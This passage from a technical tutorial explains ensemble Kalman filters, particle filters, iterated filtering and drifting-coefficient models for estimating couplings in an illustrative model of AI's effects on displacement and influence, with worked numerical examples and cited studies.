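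Those errors also add noise. *An Ensemble Adjustment Kalman Filter for Data Assimilation* (Anderson, 2001) avoids this noise by shifting and compressing the ensemble so that its mean and variance are exactly right. In tests with 20 members on a 40-variable toy model of the atmosphere, the typical error was 0.390 with this method and 0.476 with perturbed observations, when the observations themselves had an error of 2.

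### Adding a coupling to the state

To estimate a coupling, each member carries its own value of it as an extra state variable that stays constant during the forecast. This is called state augmentation. No indicator measures a coupling directly, so the filter can change it only through its covariance with something people do observe:

gain on the coupling = Cov(coupling, forecast) / (forecast variance + R)

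where R is the variance of the observation error.

In the three-variable model (whose numbers are all illustrative), suppose that the analyst knows that displacement E and influence P are both 1 this year. The prior for *b*, the coupling from displacement to influence, is 0.10 ± 0.03, where ± gives one standard deviation. Next year's influence is 0.9P + bE plus process noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, so

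forecast of P = 0.9 + 0.10 = 1.00

forecast variance = 0.0009 + 0.0016 = 0.0025

Cov(b, P) = 0.0009

An indicator then measures influence at 1.10 with an error of 0.05, so R = 0.0025. The gain on *b* is 0.0009 / 0.0050 = 0.18 and the innovation is 0.10, so the estimate of *b* rises by 0.018 to 0.118. Its variance falls by 0.18 × 0.0009 to 0.00074, a standard deviation of 0.027. The estimate of influence rises to 1.05.

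The filter splits the surprise of 0.10 in proportion to the variances, assigning 0.050 to observation error, 0.032 to process noise and 0.018 to a higher *b*.

An ensemble reaches nearly the same answer without anyone deriving the covariance. Here are five members:

| Member | *b* drawn | Process noise | Forecast of P | Its copy of the observation | Updated P | Updated *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
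| 1 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.04 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.08 | +0.05 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.12 | +0.04 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.130 |
| 5 | 0.14 | −0.03 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.161 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.117 |

The sample covariance between *b* and P is 0.00085, and the gain on *b* is 0.17. These draws are unusually well balanced, and five random draws would typically do much worse.

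The other two couplings don't change in the exact calculation, because neither affects influence within a year. Reliance on AI affects displacement through *a*, and displacement affects influence a year later, so the covariance between *a* and influence appears only in the second year. Even then it is 0.00009, a tenth of the covariance for *b*. *Estimating Model Parameters with Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation*, a review by Ruiz, Pulido and Miyoshi (2013), calls a parameter identifiable if its covariance with the observed variables is large enough to estimate it. In their own experiments with a simple atmospheric model, they dropped two of the five adjustable parameters in its convection scheme because changing them barely affected the state.

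### What one year teaches

If *a* and *c* are fixed at 0.10, the loop reinforces itself when *b* is above 0.10. The observation raises the probability of this from 50% to about 75%, mostly because the prior was centred exactly on the threshold. The growth factor has risen only from 1.000 to 1.006, and the standard deviation of *b* has fallen by 9%. An observation of 0.90 would have lowered the probability to 25%. Even if *b* were exactly 0.10, noise alone would put the indicator at least 0.10 from its forecast in about one year in eight. If all three couplings are uncertain and independent, the probability that the loop reinforces itself rises only from 43% to about 56%.

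The calculation also overstates the gain on *b*, because nobody would know this year's state exactly. With the mid-January uncertainties from the invented release calendar (0.028 for displacement and 0.041 for influence), the gain drops to 0.14 and the estimate reaches only 0.114. Santitissadeekorn and Jones (2014) point out in *Two-stage filtering for joint state-parameter estimation* that, for a given covariance, each observation moves the parameters less when the forecast of the state is more uncertain.

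A bigger simplification is that the model fixes the fading rate, which hides the earlier problem with levels. With displacement at a known level of 1, seven yearly observations would halve the standard deviation of *b*. But if the fraction of influence that survives each year is also uncertain by 0.03, and both indices stay near 1, the standard deviation of *b* can't fall below 0.021, no matter how many years of data the analyst collects.

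### When the spread gets too small

Process noise widens the spread of the states every year, but nothing widens the spread of a constant coupling, so it can only shrink. Some shrinkage is right because the data contain information, but the spread can shrink faster than that information justifies. Anderson explains that a forecast variance that is too small gives the next observation too little weight. The error then grows, the variance shrinks further, and eventually the observations have almost no effect, a failure called **filter divergence**. *Reconstructing Rayleigh–Bénard flows from temperature-only measurements using the Ensemble Kalman Filter* (2026), a study of heated fluids, reports the same decay of the gain and describes inflation as unavoidable.

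Inflation pushes the members apart again after each update:

θᵢ ← θ̄ + λ(θᵢ − θ̄)

Here θᵢ is member i's value of the parameter, θ̄ is the average, and λ is a number slightly above 1. *Transferable inference of turbulence models for urban flows* (2026) uses 1.1 and finds little difference between 1.05 and 1.2. Anderson multiplied the variance instead, and the best factors in his test were 1.01 for his own method and 1.12 for perturbed observations.

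An engineer with thousands of observations can tolerate such values, but they would be a poor choice for yearly social data, where an analyst has only a dozen. In the worked example, a year of evidence reduced the standard deviation of *b* from 0.030 to 0.027, and an inflation factor of 1.1 would raise it back to 0.030. The estimate would keep its new mean, but the filter would discard the year's entire gain in certainty.

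Two refinements tie the inflation to the spread actually lost. One, relaxation to prior spread, sets

λ = 1 + κ(σ_prior − σ_posterior) / σ_posterior

so that a fraction κ of the lost spread returns. *Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation for Material Model Characterization in High-Velocity Impact* (2025) uses κ = 0.7 with a cap of 1.2 on λ, and finds that this converges faster and more reliably than a constant factor. For *b*, it would still return the standard deviation to 0.029. The same study found that a very poor starting guess could make the spread collapse before the mean got near the truth. Its remedy, "parameter rejuvenation", widens the parameter ensemble towards its initial relative spread when the spread has collapsed and the innovations are also inconsistent with the forecasts.

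Liu and West proposed a gentler method in 2001. It draws each member slightly towards the average and then adds noise:

θᵢ ← αθᵢ + (1 − α)θ̄ + noise with variance (1 − α²)V

V is the current variance of the parameter. The first two terms reduce the variance to α²V and the noise restores it to V, so the method creates new values without cancelling what the filter has learned. Santitissadeekorn and Jones suggest an α between 0.95 and 0.99. With 0.98, each value of *b* would move 2% of the way to the average and then receive noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. But the method can't restore spread that has already been lost. Adding noise without the shrinkage would restore it, but would also add the assumption that the real coupling drifts.

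### Correlations that arise by chance

The sample correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 1/√(N − 1) in an ensemble of N members, or 0.23 with 20 members. If *a* and the forecast of influence had a chance correlation of this size, the gain for *a* would be 0.07. The innovation of 0.10 would then move *a* by 0.007, more than a third of the legitimate change in *b*, although the observation contains no information about *a*.

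The chance movements partly cancel over time, but the loss of spread accumulates. With 20 members and a forecast as uncertain as the observation, each irrelevant observation removes an average of about 2.6% of the variance of *a*. Forty of them, or ten years of quarterly data, would reduce its standard deviation by about 40%, which would look like steady learning.

Weather forecasters deal with this by **localisation**, which multiplies each sample covariance by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls with distance, so that a thermometer in Oslo can't change the estimated wind over Peru. Anderson used it in his tests. The variables in a model of society have no such distances between them. The nearest substitute is the model's structure, which allows the analyst to set the covariance between *a* and influence to zero in the first year, because *a* affects influence only from the second year on.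 Keeping it at zero after that would discard real evidence.

For a small model, using more ensemble members is the better solution. Moldovan and colleagues note that sampling error falls as 1/√N and that typical ensembles have 60 to 100 members, because each run of a large model takes a lot of computation. The three-variable model takes almost none. The typical error in the gain on *b* would be 0.06 with 20 members, 0.03 with 100 and 0.003 with 10,000. With 10,000 members, chance correlations are about 0.01, so localisation would make little difference.

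### When more members don't help

The update assumes a straight-line relation between the parameter and the observation, and a larger ensemble doesn't remove the errors this causes. *Dynamical Low-Rank Ensemble Kalman filter for State/Parameter estimation* (2026) notes that a very large ensemble converges to the correct distribution only when the dynamics are linear. Adding a parameter can make a linear model nonlinear. Ruiz and colleagues explain that this happens whenever the equations multiply a parameter by a state. The three-variable model does this in the term bE, and the worked example avoided the problem only because E was known.

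The failure is worst for parameters that set the size of the noise. If process noise is larger than assumed, influence will be further from its forecast, but as often below as above. The covariance between the size of the noise and the forecast is therefore zero, and so is the gain for that parameter. *A Bayesian adaptive ensemble Kalman filter for sequential state and parameter estimation* (Stroud, Katzfuss and Wikle, 2016) cites two earlier studies in which augmentation failed on variance parameters for this reason.

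Golightly, Heaps and colleagues (2025), in *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models*, measured how bad this can get. They simulated 50 observations of a quantity that noise pushes around while it drifts back towards an average. They then compared an augmented filter with their own nested filter over 100 runs, checking both against a long, accurate calculation. The errors below are the average differences in the posterior mean of each parameter's logarithm:

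| | Nested filter | Augmented filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1,000 parameter values with about 100 members each | 25,000 members |
| Computing time | 43 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Error for the speed of return | 0.004 | 0.086 |
| Error for the long-run average | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| Error for the size of the noise | 0.0003 | 0.890 |

An error of 0.89 in the logarithm corresponds to a factor of about 2.4. The augmented filter had 25,000 members and a perfectly specified model, so the error can't be explained by a small sample or a wrong equation.

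This matters for couplings too, because the assumed process noise determines how much of each surprise the filter attributes to *b*. If the noise's true standard deviation were 0.08 instead of 0.04, the correct gain on *b* would be 0.09, half the value in the worked example, and an augmented filter would never correct the mistake.

Stroud and colleagues instead judge each candidate value by how probable it made the innovation. For an innovation e whose calculated variance is S, that probability is proportional to

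S^(−1/2) × exp(−e² / 2S)

With process noise of 0.04, S is 0.0050, and with 0.08 it is 0.0098. The innovation of 0.10 is 1.17 times as likely under the larger value, whereas an innovation of zero would have been 1.40 times as likely under the smaller one. One year is too little evidence to choose between them, so the analyst has to multiply these factors over many years. Estimating the noise separately each year and averaging the results is a mistake. In a simulated example by Stroud and colleagues, that average was still biased after 10,000 observations, whereas the accumulated probabilities converged on the true value.

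The update can also push a member's parameter outside its allowed range, for example to a negative rainfall rate. Ruiz and colleagues describe the common fix of filtering a transformed parameter, such as its logarithm, and warn that this can add nonlinearity. Using the logarithm for a coupling would also rule out negative values.

### Separate filters for states and couplings

A dual filter updates the parameters first, reruns the forecast with the new values, and then updates the state. *A Bayesian Consistent Dual Ensemble Kalman Filter for State-Parameter Estimation* (Ait-El-Fquih, El Gharamti and Hoteit, 2015) compared this with ordinary augmentation on a simulated aquifer, using water levels measured in wells to estimate how easily water flows through the ground. With 300 members, the average error in the water level was 0.160 meters for the dual filter and 0.161 for the augmented one.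 The dual filter's advantage reached 9% only with 1,000 members.

The standard dual filter partly counts the same observation twice. In the worked example, after raising *b* to 0.118, it would forecast influence of 1.018 and then apply the observation again, ending at 1.058 instead of the exact answer, 1.05. Ait-El-Fquih and colleagues derived a version that is consistent with Bayes' rule. It first uses the new observation to revise the previous state, then updates the parameters and reruns the model. Over ten further test aquifers, it estimated the ground's properties about 17% more accurately than either older method. The advantage was about 24% with daily data but shrank as observations became less frequent, so the method is less promising for quarterly and yearly indicators.

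Another approach keeps the ensemble Kalman filter for the states but estimates the parameters with a particle filter, which weights each candidate value by how well it predicted the data. Santitissadeekorn and Jones tested this on the same kind of 40-variable model that Anderson used, with half of the variables observed. They estimated the strength and wavelength of an outside force, starting from badly wrong guesses. In 20 runs, this split filter, with 200 candidate values and 50 state members, estimated both more accurately than an augmented filter with 250 members, which converged slowly and to a wrong value. In a second test, the forecasting model replaced some fast processes with a rough approximation. The augmented filter's forecasts drifted away from the data and eventually grew without bound, while the split filter recovered the average effect of the missing processes.

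Golightly and colleagues give every candidate parameter value its own ensemble. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, their filter copies those and moves the copies to nearby values, accepting each move depending on how well the new value fits all the data so far. On a ten-variable test model, this needed 249 state members per candidate, while a method using only particle filters needed 4,762 particles and took about 19 times as long. Their filter can be slightly less accurate. In a predator-prey model with only 20 observations of the prey, it was four times as fast but somewhat underestimated two of the three parameters.

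One application of the nested filter has a data problem much like that of AI's effects on society. It tracks the oak processionary moth, a pest, in two London parks with one observation per park per year from 2013 to 2024. Two of the unknowns are couplings, which represent the pressure that the infestation in each park puts on the other. The nested filter gave much the same answers as a more accurate but slower method, and the fitted model could reproduce the counts of trees from which nests had been removed. These results show that the computation is feasible with 12 yearly observations per park, but the estimated couplings could still be wrong because both methods used the same equations and nobody has measured the true values.

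The same reservation applies to most of this literature because, as Ruiz and colleagues observe, researchers have mostly tested these methods on simulated data in which the unknown parameters were the only thing wrong with the model. They cite one weather model in which estimating parameters from real observations reduced the bias near the ground, but they add that a parameter in an imperfect model has no true value, only one that works best by some chosen measure.

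### Choosing the settings and checking the innovations

For the three-variable model, 10,000 members and no inflation would be a sensible start. If the spread collapses even at that size, sampling error is no longer a plausible cause, so the analyst should check the assumed variances and the equations before adding inflation. Models that take a lot of computation need smaller ensembles. The urban-flow study used 70 members after a test with 90 changed its parameters by less than 5%, and this comparison is easy to repeat for any model.

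An even simpler option is to run ordinary Kalman filters over a grid of coupling values. Once the couplings are fixed, the three-variable model is linear and the ordinary Kalman filter is exact. The analyst can choose, say, 41 values of each coupling, run one filter for each of the 68,921 combinations, and weight the combinations with the formula that Stroud and colleagues use. This avoids both sampling error and the straight-line assumption. As they point out, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so a grid would be impractical for a model with all six links and their fading rates.

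The innovations are the main evidence of whether the method is working, whichever one the analyst uses. Dividing each innovation by its calculated standard deviation makes them comparable. In the worked example this gives 0.10 / 0.071 = 1.4, which is not unusual.

| Check | Healthy result | What a departure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the scaled innovations | Near 0 | A biased indicator or a missing trend |
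| Average of their squares | Near 1 | Above 1, the calculated uncertainty is too small; below 1, it is too large |
| Correlation between one innovation and the next | Near 0 | Positive, the gain is too low; negative, it is too high |
| Rank of the observation among the members' predictions, observation noise included | Every rank equally common | Mostly at the extremes, too little spread; mostly in the middle, too much |

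Anderson used the ranks, along with the ratio of error to spread, in his simulations, where he knew the truth. His ratio came out within 0.3% of its ideal value, but that took 1,000 time steps. With 12 yearly innovations, the average square would fall between 0.37 and 1.94 in 95% of cases even if the filter were perfect. If the calculated variance were half the true one, this check would detect the error just under half of the time. A bad result also doesn't show whether the forecast variance or the observation error variance is wrong, because the size of an innovation depends on their sum. *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods* (2018) surveys techniques for estimating model error and observation error together, but separating them also takes a long record.

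Simulation can make up for some of the missing data. The analyst can pick a true value of *b*, generate 1,000 artificial histories of 12 years each, and run the filter on each one. If the filter's 90% intervals contain the true value in only 700 of the histories, they are too narrow even when every equation is correct. Intervals from real data will probably contain the true value even less often.

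## Particle filters and iterated filtering with few observations

The ensemble Kalman filter assumes that uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, and a threshold can break that assumption. Suppose that influence in the three-variable model jumps by 0.20 once displacement passes a certain level (the threshold and the numbers are invented). If there is a 50% chance that displacement has passed it, next year's influence will be near 1.00 or near 1.20. A Kalman filter centres its forecast on the average, 1.10, although influence is unlikely to be near that value. If an indicator with an error of 0.05 then read 1.10, the filter would narrow its estimate around 1.10. Bayes' rule would instead give a distribution with two peaks, at about 1.04 and 1.16.

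Uncertainty can also be lopsided. With an annual growth factor of 1.00 ± 0.03, a disturbance shrinks by 46% over 20 years at the lower end but grows by 81% at the upper end.

Ambiguous indicators also make estimation harder. Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993), in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*, simulated an indicator that depends on the square of the state, so it reveals the state's size but not its sign. They first applied an extended Kalman filter, which approximates curved relations with straight lines, and its 95% intervals contained the true state only about 30% of the time. Lobbying data could be similarly ambiguous, because companies may spend heavily both when they are winning and when they are losing.

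### The bootstrap particle filter

Gordon and colleagues proposed a filter that also uses a set of samples, called particles, but never moves them towards the data. It repeats these steps for each observation:

1. **Propagate.** Run every particle forward through the model, with its own random draw of process noise.
2. **Weight.** Calculate how probable the observation would be if that particle were right, then rescale these numbers so that they sum to 1.
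3. **Resample.** Draw a new set of the same size, with replacement, choosing each particle with a probability equal to its weight.

Particles that fit the observation well appear several times in the new set, and most that fit badly disappear. The equations can have any form and the noise any distribution, because the analyst only has to simulate the model and calculate the probability of an observation. In the test with the squared indicator, 500 particles were enough to keep the estimate close to the true state most of the time.

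The three-variable model gives a small example, again with invented numbers. Suppose *b*, the coupling from displacement to influence, is either 0.08 or 0.12, with even odds. The other couplings are 0.10, so the loop fades by 0.7% a year if *b* is 0.08 and grows by 0.6% a year if it is 0.12. Displacement and influence are both 1 this year, so the forecasts of next year's influence are 0.98 and 1.02. The indicator then comes in at 1.10. Process noise of 0.04 and an observation error of 0.05 combine to √(0.0016 + 0.0025) = 0.064, so the observation favors the higher coupling by a factor of

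exp{[(1.10 − 0.98)² − (1.10 − 1.02)²] / (2 × 0.0041)} = exp(0.98) ≈ 2.65

The weights are therefore about 27% (1/3.65) for 0.08 and 73% for 0.12. If 1,000 particles were split evenly between the two values before the update, about 274 would carry 0.08 afterwards and 726 would carry 0.12. An observation of 1.00, halfway between the forecasts, would have left both weights at 50%.

An ensemble Kalman filter would get the same average for *b*, 0.109, but it would do so by moving the members at 0.08 to around 0.091 and those at 0.12 to around 0.127. The analyst had ruled out both new values.

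### Weight collapse

The particle filter's main weakness is that a few particles can end up with nearly all the weight. A common measure of this is the effective number of particles, 1/Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight of particle i. It equals the total number when the weights are equal, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. If an indicator is as noisy as its forecast, a typical observation reduces the effective number to about 62% of the total. Three such independent indicators reduce it to 24%, and ten reduce it to less than 1%.

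In *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, Snyder ran 1,000 particles through a single update in systems of 10, 40 and 160 independent variables, each with its own observation. As the number of variables rose, the largest weight was close to 1 more often. Resampling can't fix this, because it chooses particles according to the same weights. In a similar example with 200 variables, *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) found that the filter needed at least 10¹¹ particles.

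The collapse depends only indirectly on the number of variables. Snyder shows that, in large systems, the number of particles must grow like exp(τ²/2) to keep the largest weight stable, where τ² is the variance, across particles, of the logarithm of the observation's probability. More precise data can therefore make the collapse worse, because fewer particles land near the observation. By Snyder's formulas, an indicator whose error is as large as its forecast's contributes 2.5 to τ², and one with half that error contributes 28.

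One remedy is to use the new observation when generating the particles, so that more of them land near it. Snyder finds that this can delay the collapse considerably, although the required number of particles still grows exponentially. Because the remedy works by steering the process noise, it doesn't help with models that lack such noise or with constant couplings, which have none.

Malleson, Minors and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating crowds in real time with agent-based modelling and a particle filter*, measured how many particles a filter needs to track a simulated crowd crossing a railway station. One run of the model served as the truth, and the filter received everybody's position, with some noise, every 100 steps. The filter also had each person's top speed, destination and time of entry. The only thing left to chance was whether a fast walker would pass a slower one on the left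 or the right. Ten particles could track 10 people accurately, but tracking 40 people about as well took roughly 10,000. Malleson and colleagues expect a realistic model with hundreds or thousands of people to need millions of particles. They didn't try to estimate any parameters.

The three-variable model is small enough to avoid weight collapse, but a model that treated the fifty US states separately, with three indicators each, would have 150 observations in every update. Malleson and colleagues suggest filtering aggregate quantities, such as crowd density, which may be more practical for a model of individual firms or voters. An advantage of particle filters for such models is that they keep each simulated history intact. A Kalman filter might move a firm to a meaningless state halfway between having automated its call center and not having done so.

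### Why constant couplings run out of values

Resampling only copies existing values of a coupling, and process noise changes the copied states but not the copied couplings. With 1,000 particles and uninformative data, simple random resampling would leave about 632 distinct values of *b* after one observation, 136 after 12 and 46 after 40. Informative data would remove values faster. In the two-hypothesis example, a run of high readings could eliminate every particle with *b* = 0.08, and later data could not restore that value.

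Ionides, Bretó and King (2006), in *Inference for nonlinear dynamical systems*, compare filtering with fixed parameters to "natural selection without mutation". Gordon and colleagues suggested adding a small random jitter to the resampled particles. Malleson and colleagues did this for positions in their crowd model, and doubling the jitter from 0.25 to 0.5 made their errors substantially larger. Jitter also treats a constant coupling as if it drifted, so old observations gradually lose their influence.

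### Iterated filtering

Iterated filtering uses jitter temporarily, to search for the parameter values that make the data most probable. These values are the **maximum likelihood estimate**. In the version by Ionides, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Inference for dynamic and latent variable models via iterated, perturbed Bayes maps*, the procedure is:

1. Start with a swarm of particles, each with its own parameter values.
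2. Go through the data in order. At each observation, perturb every particle's parameters slightly, then propagate, weight and resample.
3. Use the final swarm to start another pass through the same data, with smaller perturbations.
4. Repeat until the estimates stop improving.

Each pass multiplies the swarm's distribution by the likelihood again. If we ignore the perturbations, a parameter value with half the likelihood of the best one has a relative weight of 1/2 after one pass, 1/1,024 after ten and practically zero after 100. Ionides, Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the swarm concentrates around the maximum as the perturbations become small. In practice a search can get stuck, so they recommend running several from different starting points.

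One test of iterated filtering used an example with two parameters in which the data determine a combination of the two much better than either one alone. The 2006 version, which updates the parameters by averaging estimates from different times, never got near the maximum likelihood in 30 runs, while the newer version nearly always did. The data likewise determine a combination of *b* and the rate at which influence fades better than either one alone.

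Like the bootstrap filter, iterated filtering needs only simulations of the model, not formulas for how probable each change of state is. *Informing policy via dynamic models*, a study of cholera in Haiti, describes it as the only method of this kind known to have worked for maximising the likelihood of arbitrary nonlinear models. It also works well with other filters. *Inference and control of the nosocomial transmission of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, a study of hospital infections, applied it to a model of individual patients, using an ensemble Kalman filter in each pass.

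### Particle MCMC and SMC²

Iterated filtering returns a best estimate, but a decision about AI policy would usually need the whole posterior. **Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo** (particle MCMC) approximates the posterior by trying one set of parameter values after another. For each new set, it runs a particle filter through all the data to estimate the likelihood, then accepts or rejects the set by comparing its prior probability and likelihood with those of the current one. The accepted values form a sample from the correct posterior even though each likelihood is only an estimate, as long as the estimates are right on average and the chain runs long enough.

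Running particle MCMC for long enough can take thousands of passes. In the two-parameter example, Ionides, Nguyen and colleagues gave particle MCMC 100 times as much computation as iterated filtering, and the individual chains still explored the posterior poorly. Particle MCMC also has to be rerun when a new observation arrives, because the old sample comes from the posterior without that observation.

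**SMC²** avoids this restart by placing one particle filter inside another. It keeps M sets of parameter values, each with its own N state particles, and reweights the sets whenever an observation arrives. When the effective number of sets falls too low, SMC² resamples them and tries to move each copy to nearby parameter values with a particle MCMC step. These moves supply the new parameter values that a plain particle filter lacks, without assuming that the parameters drift.

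The moves take the most computation because each one filters the whole series again. Golightly and colleagues explain that the computation for a round of moves after t observations is proportional to t × M × N. With 12 yearly observations and 1,000 particles at each level, a round takes 12 million one-year steps, which is little computation for a model with three equations.

In 2025, Golightly and colleagues proposed a nested filter for larger models that replaces the inner particle filters with ensemble Kalman filters. To reduce the computation that the moves require, their algorithm predicts the likelihood of a new parameter value from nearby values it has already tested, and rejects many poor candidates before rerunning the data. Golightly and colleagues report that Temfack and Wyse independently developed the same nesting for epidemic models in 2025.

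### Fifty years of cholera deaths

Iterated filtering can estimate many parameters from a long record. Ionides, Bretó and King used it to fit a model of susceptible, infected and recovered people to monthly cholera deaths in Dhaka from 1891 to 1940, about 600 observations. They estimated 15 parameters, including the number of people in each group at the start. They fixed life expectancy and the average duration of immunity in advance because some combinations of parameters were hard to tell apart.

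To find out whether people caught cholera only from one another or also from a reservoir in the environment, such as contaminated water, they calculated a **likelihood profile**. They fixed one parameter at a series of values, found the best values of all the others each time, and recorded how well the model fit. The 99% interval for the reservoir was 29 to 83 infections per million inhabitants per month, which excludes zero. Each evaluation of the likelihood took about 15 minutes on a desktop computer of the time.

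They also looked for an effect of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. August deaths were almost uncorrelated with a climate index that falls during El Niño (−0.04), but the model's forecast errors for August were correlated with it (−0.36). The model had accounted for the epidemic's own dynamics, such as immunity from earlier outbreaks, which otherwise hid the effect. Forecast errors from a model of society could reveal a coupling in the same way. However, the researchers found this after looking at the months separately. The August and September correlations each had a p-value of 0.005, which rises to 0.06 after allowing for 12 comparisons, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

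King and Ionides later challenged one of the assumptions by analysing deaths in 26 districts of Bengal with models that allowed for different kinds of immunity. These models fitted the data much better than earlier ones, and implied that most exposures led only to immunity that faded within weeks to months. A narrow interval from one model does not account for the possibility that the model's assumptions are wrong.

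Ionides, Nguyen and colleagues also compared the algorithms on a related cholera model, which is a demanding test. They ran 100 searches with each version of iterated filtering, using 10,000 particles and 100 passes per search. The newer version was considerably more effective, even though the settings had been developed for the older one. They also tried particle MCMC, but it failed to converge.

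### The profile of a short yearly series

A dozen yearly observations would tell us far less. Take the earlier example of 12 years of perfect measurements, in which displacement has a standard deviation of 0.05, and suppose that displacement varied around 1 and that the best estimate of *b* is 0.12. The analyst may also need to add a constant to the equation for influence:

P′ = 0.9P + bE + m

The constant m stands for anything that pushes influence steadily up or down, including an arbitrary choice of zero for the index. The table shows how far the log-likelihood falls below its maximum at different values of *b*. Values of *b* where it falls by less than 1.92 are inside the 95% interval.

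| Value of *b* | Fall if m is known to be 0 | Fall if m is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | over 600 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 54 | 0.14 |
| 0.08 | 6.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 6.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 122 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | over 800 | 2.2 |
| **95% interval** | **0.10 to 0.14** | **−0.33 to 0.57** |

Not knowing the constant m makes the interval for *b* about 20 times as wide, because the average level of influence, which provides most of the information about *b* when m is known, becomes uninformative. With the other couplings at 0.10, the wide interval includes values of *b* that give a loop that growing public opposition would weaken, a broken loop, and a loop that grows by 8% a year. If the true value of *b* were 0.10, the maximum likelihood estimate would be negative in about a third of such histories.

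The final swarm of an iterated filter would not show this. After 100 passes, the algorithm has in effect treated 12 years of data as 1,200, so the swarm's spread can be a tenth of the real uncertainty. An analyst who used that spread as a standard error could report 0.12 ± 0.02 when the data support only 0.12 ± 0.23. Particle MCMC and SMC² would avoid this mistake, but their posterior would be almost exactly the prior.

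### Choosing a method

For the three-variable model, a grid of ordinary Kalman filters is still the best choice. Particle methods become worthwhile if the analyst adds a threshold or a choice between regimes. Models close to chaos need a different approach because tiny changes in their states or parameters can interfere with estimation, as Fasiolo, Pya and Wood explain in *A Comparison of Inferential Methods for Highly Nonlinear State Space Models*. One option is to compare summaries of the simulated and real data, such as their averages and typical swings, instead of matching every observation.

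| Method | Best suited to | Result | Main cost | Can it update as data arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of Kalman filters | A linear model with a few unknown parameters | Full posterior | Grows exponentially with the number of parameters | Yes |
| Ensemble Kalman filter | Many states and roughly bell-shaped uncertainty | Approximate posterior | One ensemble of model runs | Yes |
| Bootstrap particle filter | Thresholds or a few rival hypotheses, with few states | Posterior for the states, weights for the hypotheses | Grows steeply with the number of independent indicators | Yes |
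| Iterated filtering | Nonlinear models with many constant parameters | Best estimate; intervals require a profile | Many passes through the data, from several starting points | No, it needs new passes through the whole series |
| Particle MCMC | A one-time analysis with few parameters | Full posterior | Often thousands of passes | No |
| SMC² | Constant couplings in a small nonlinear model | Full posterior after each observation | Filtering the whole series again at each round of moves | Yes |
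| Nested ensemble Kalman filter | Constant couplings in a model with many states | Approximate posterior after each observation | As for SMC², but with fewer model runs | Yes |
| Summary-based methods | Models close to chaos | Approximate posterior or best estimate | Many simulations, and some lost information | Usually not |

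## Allowing the couplings to change

The filters described so far treat each coupling as constant, but real couplings probably change as AI, companies and laws do. In the three-variable model, *a* could rise as AI systems progress from helping with tasks to doing whole jobs, and a cap on campaign spending could lower *b*. People also adapt to new policies, so a coupling estimated before a law passes may be wrong afterwards. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that it is a mistake to judge a new policy with equations that hold people's behavior fixed, and *Drifts and Volatilities* (Cogley and Sargent, 2003) connects his argument to models with changing coefficients.

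Economists have tracked such changes for decades with **time-varying parameter** models, which add noise to a parameter because the analyst thinks it really changes. Some ensemble filters also add noise to parameters, but only to keep the ensemble's spread from collapsing.

### A regression with a drifting coefficient

With one explanatory variable, the model is

yₜ = βₜxₜ + uₜ

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + vₜ

The first line is an ordinary regression, except that the coefficient β can differ from year to year. The second makes the coefficient a random walk, so each year's value is last year's plus a random change. Together they form a state-space model with the coefficient as the state, and a Kalman filter can estimate the coefficient. The same equations can track *b* in the three-variable model if β is *b*, x is displacement, and y is next year's influence minus the 0.9P left over from this year.

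Suppose that displacement stays at 1 and that the analyst knows both indices at the start of each year. Each year then gives one reading of *b*, with an error of 0.064 from process noise and observation error combined. Let V be the variance of the estimate after a reading, q the standard deviation of a year's drift, and R the variance of the reading's error. Before the next reading, drift raises the variance to V + q². The reading then lowers it to (V + q²)R / (V + q² + R). Uncertainty stops falling when a reading removes only as much variance as a year of drift adds, which gives V² + q²V − q²R = 0, or

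V = [−q² + √(q⁴ + 4q²R)] / 2

If *b* drifts by 0.01 a year, q² is 0.0001. With R at 0.0041, V is 0.00059, so the standard deviation of *b* never falls below about 0.024, however long the record. That is only a fifth less than the prior's standard deviation of 0.030. If *b* were constant, 12 years of readings would reduce the standard deviation to 0.016.

Better indicators lower this floor slowly. When the drift is small, the floor is roughly the square root of the product of the drift and the reading error, so halving it requires readings four times as precise. Even with a perfect indicator of influence, the process noise of 0.04 would remain and the floor would be 0.019. If *b* drifts by more than about 0.016 a year, the floor is above 0.030, so the analyst will eventually be less certain about the current value of *b* than at the start.

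If all three couplings drift independently by 0.01 a year and have readings of this quality, the standard deviation of the growth factor stays above about 0.014. If the growth factor were then estimated at 1.01, there would be about a one in four chance that the loop is fading.

### How much drift to assume

The analyst has to choose q, and either mistake has a cost. If q is too small, the filter ignores real change. If it is too large, the filter chases noise. The table continues the illustrative example, with the filter at its long-run gain:

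| Assumed drift per year | Gain | Floor on the calculated standard deviation of *b* | Share of a sudden change absorbed in 5 years | False movement if *b* is constant (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.018 | 32% | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.024 | 54% | 0.018 |
| 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.033 | 79% | 0.025 |
| 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.039 | 90% | 0.031 |

Assuming no drift gives the most misleading results. If *b* drifts by 0.01 a year but the filter treats it as constant, the filter's calculated standard deviation will be 0.016 after 12 years, while its typical error will be 0.027. After 50 years, the calculated standard deviation will have fallen to 0.009 and the typical error will have grown to 0.043.

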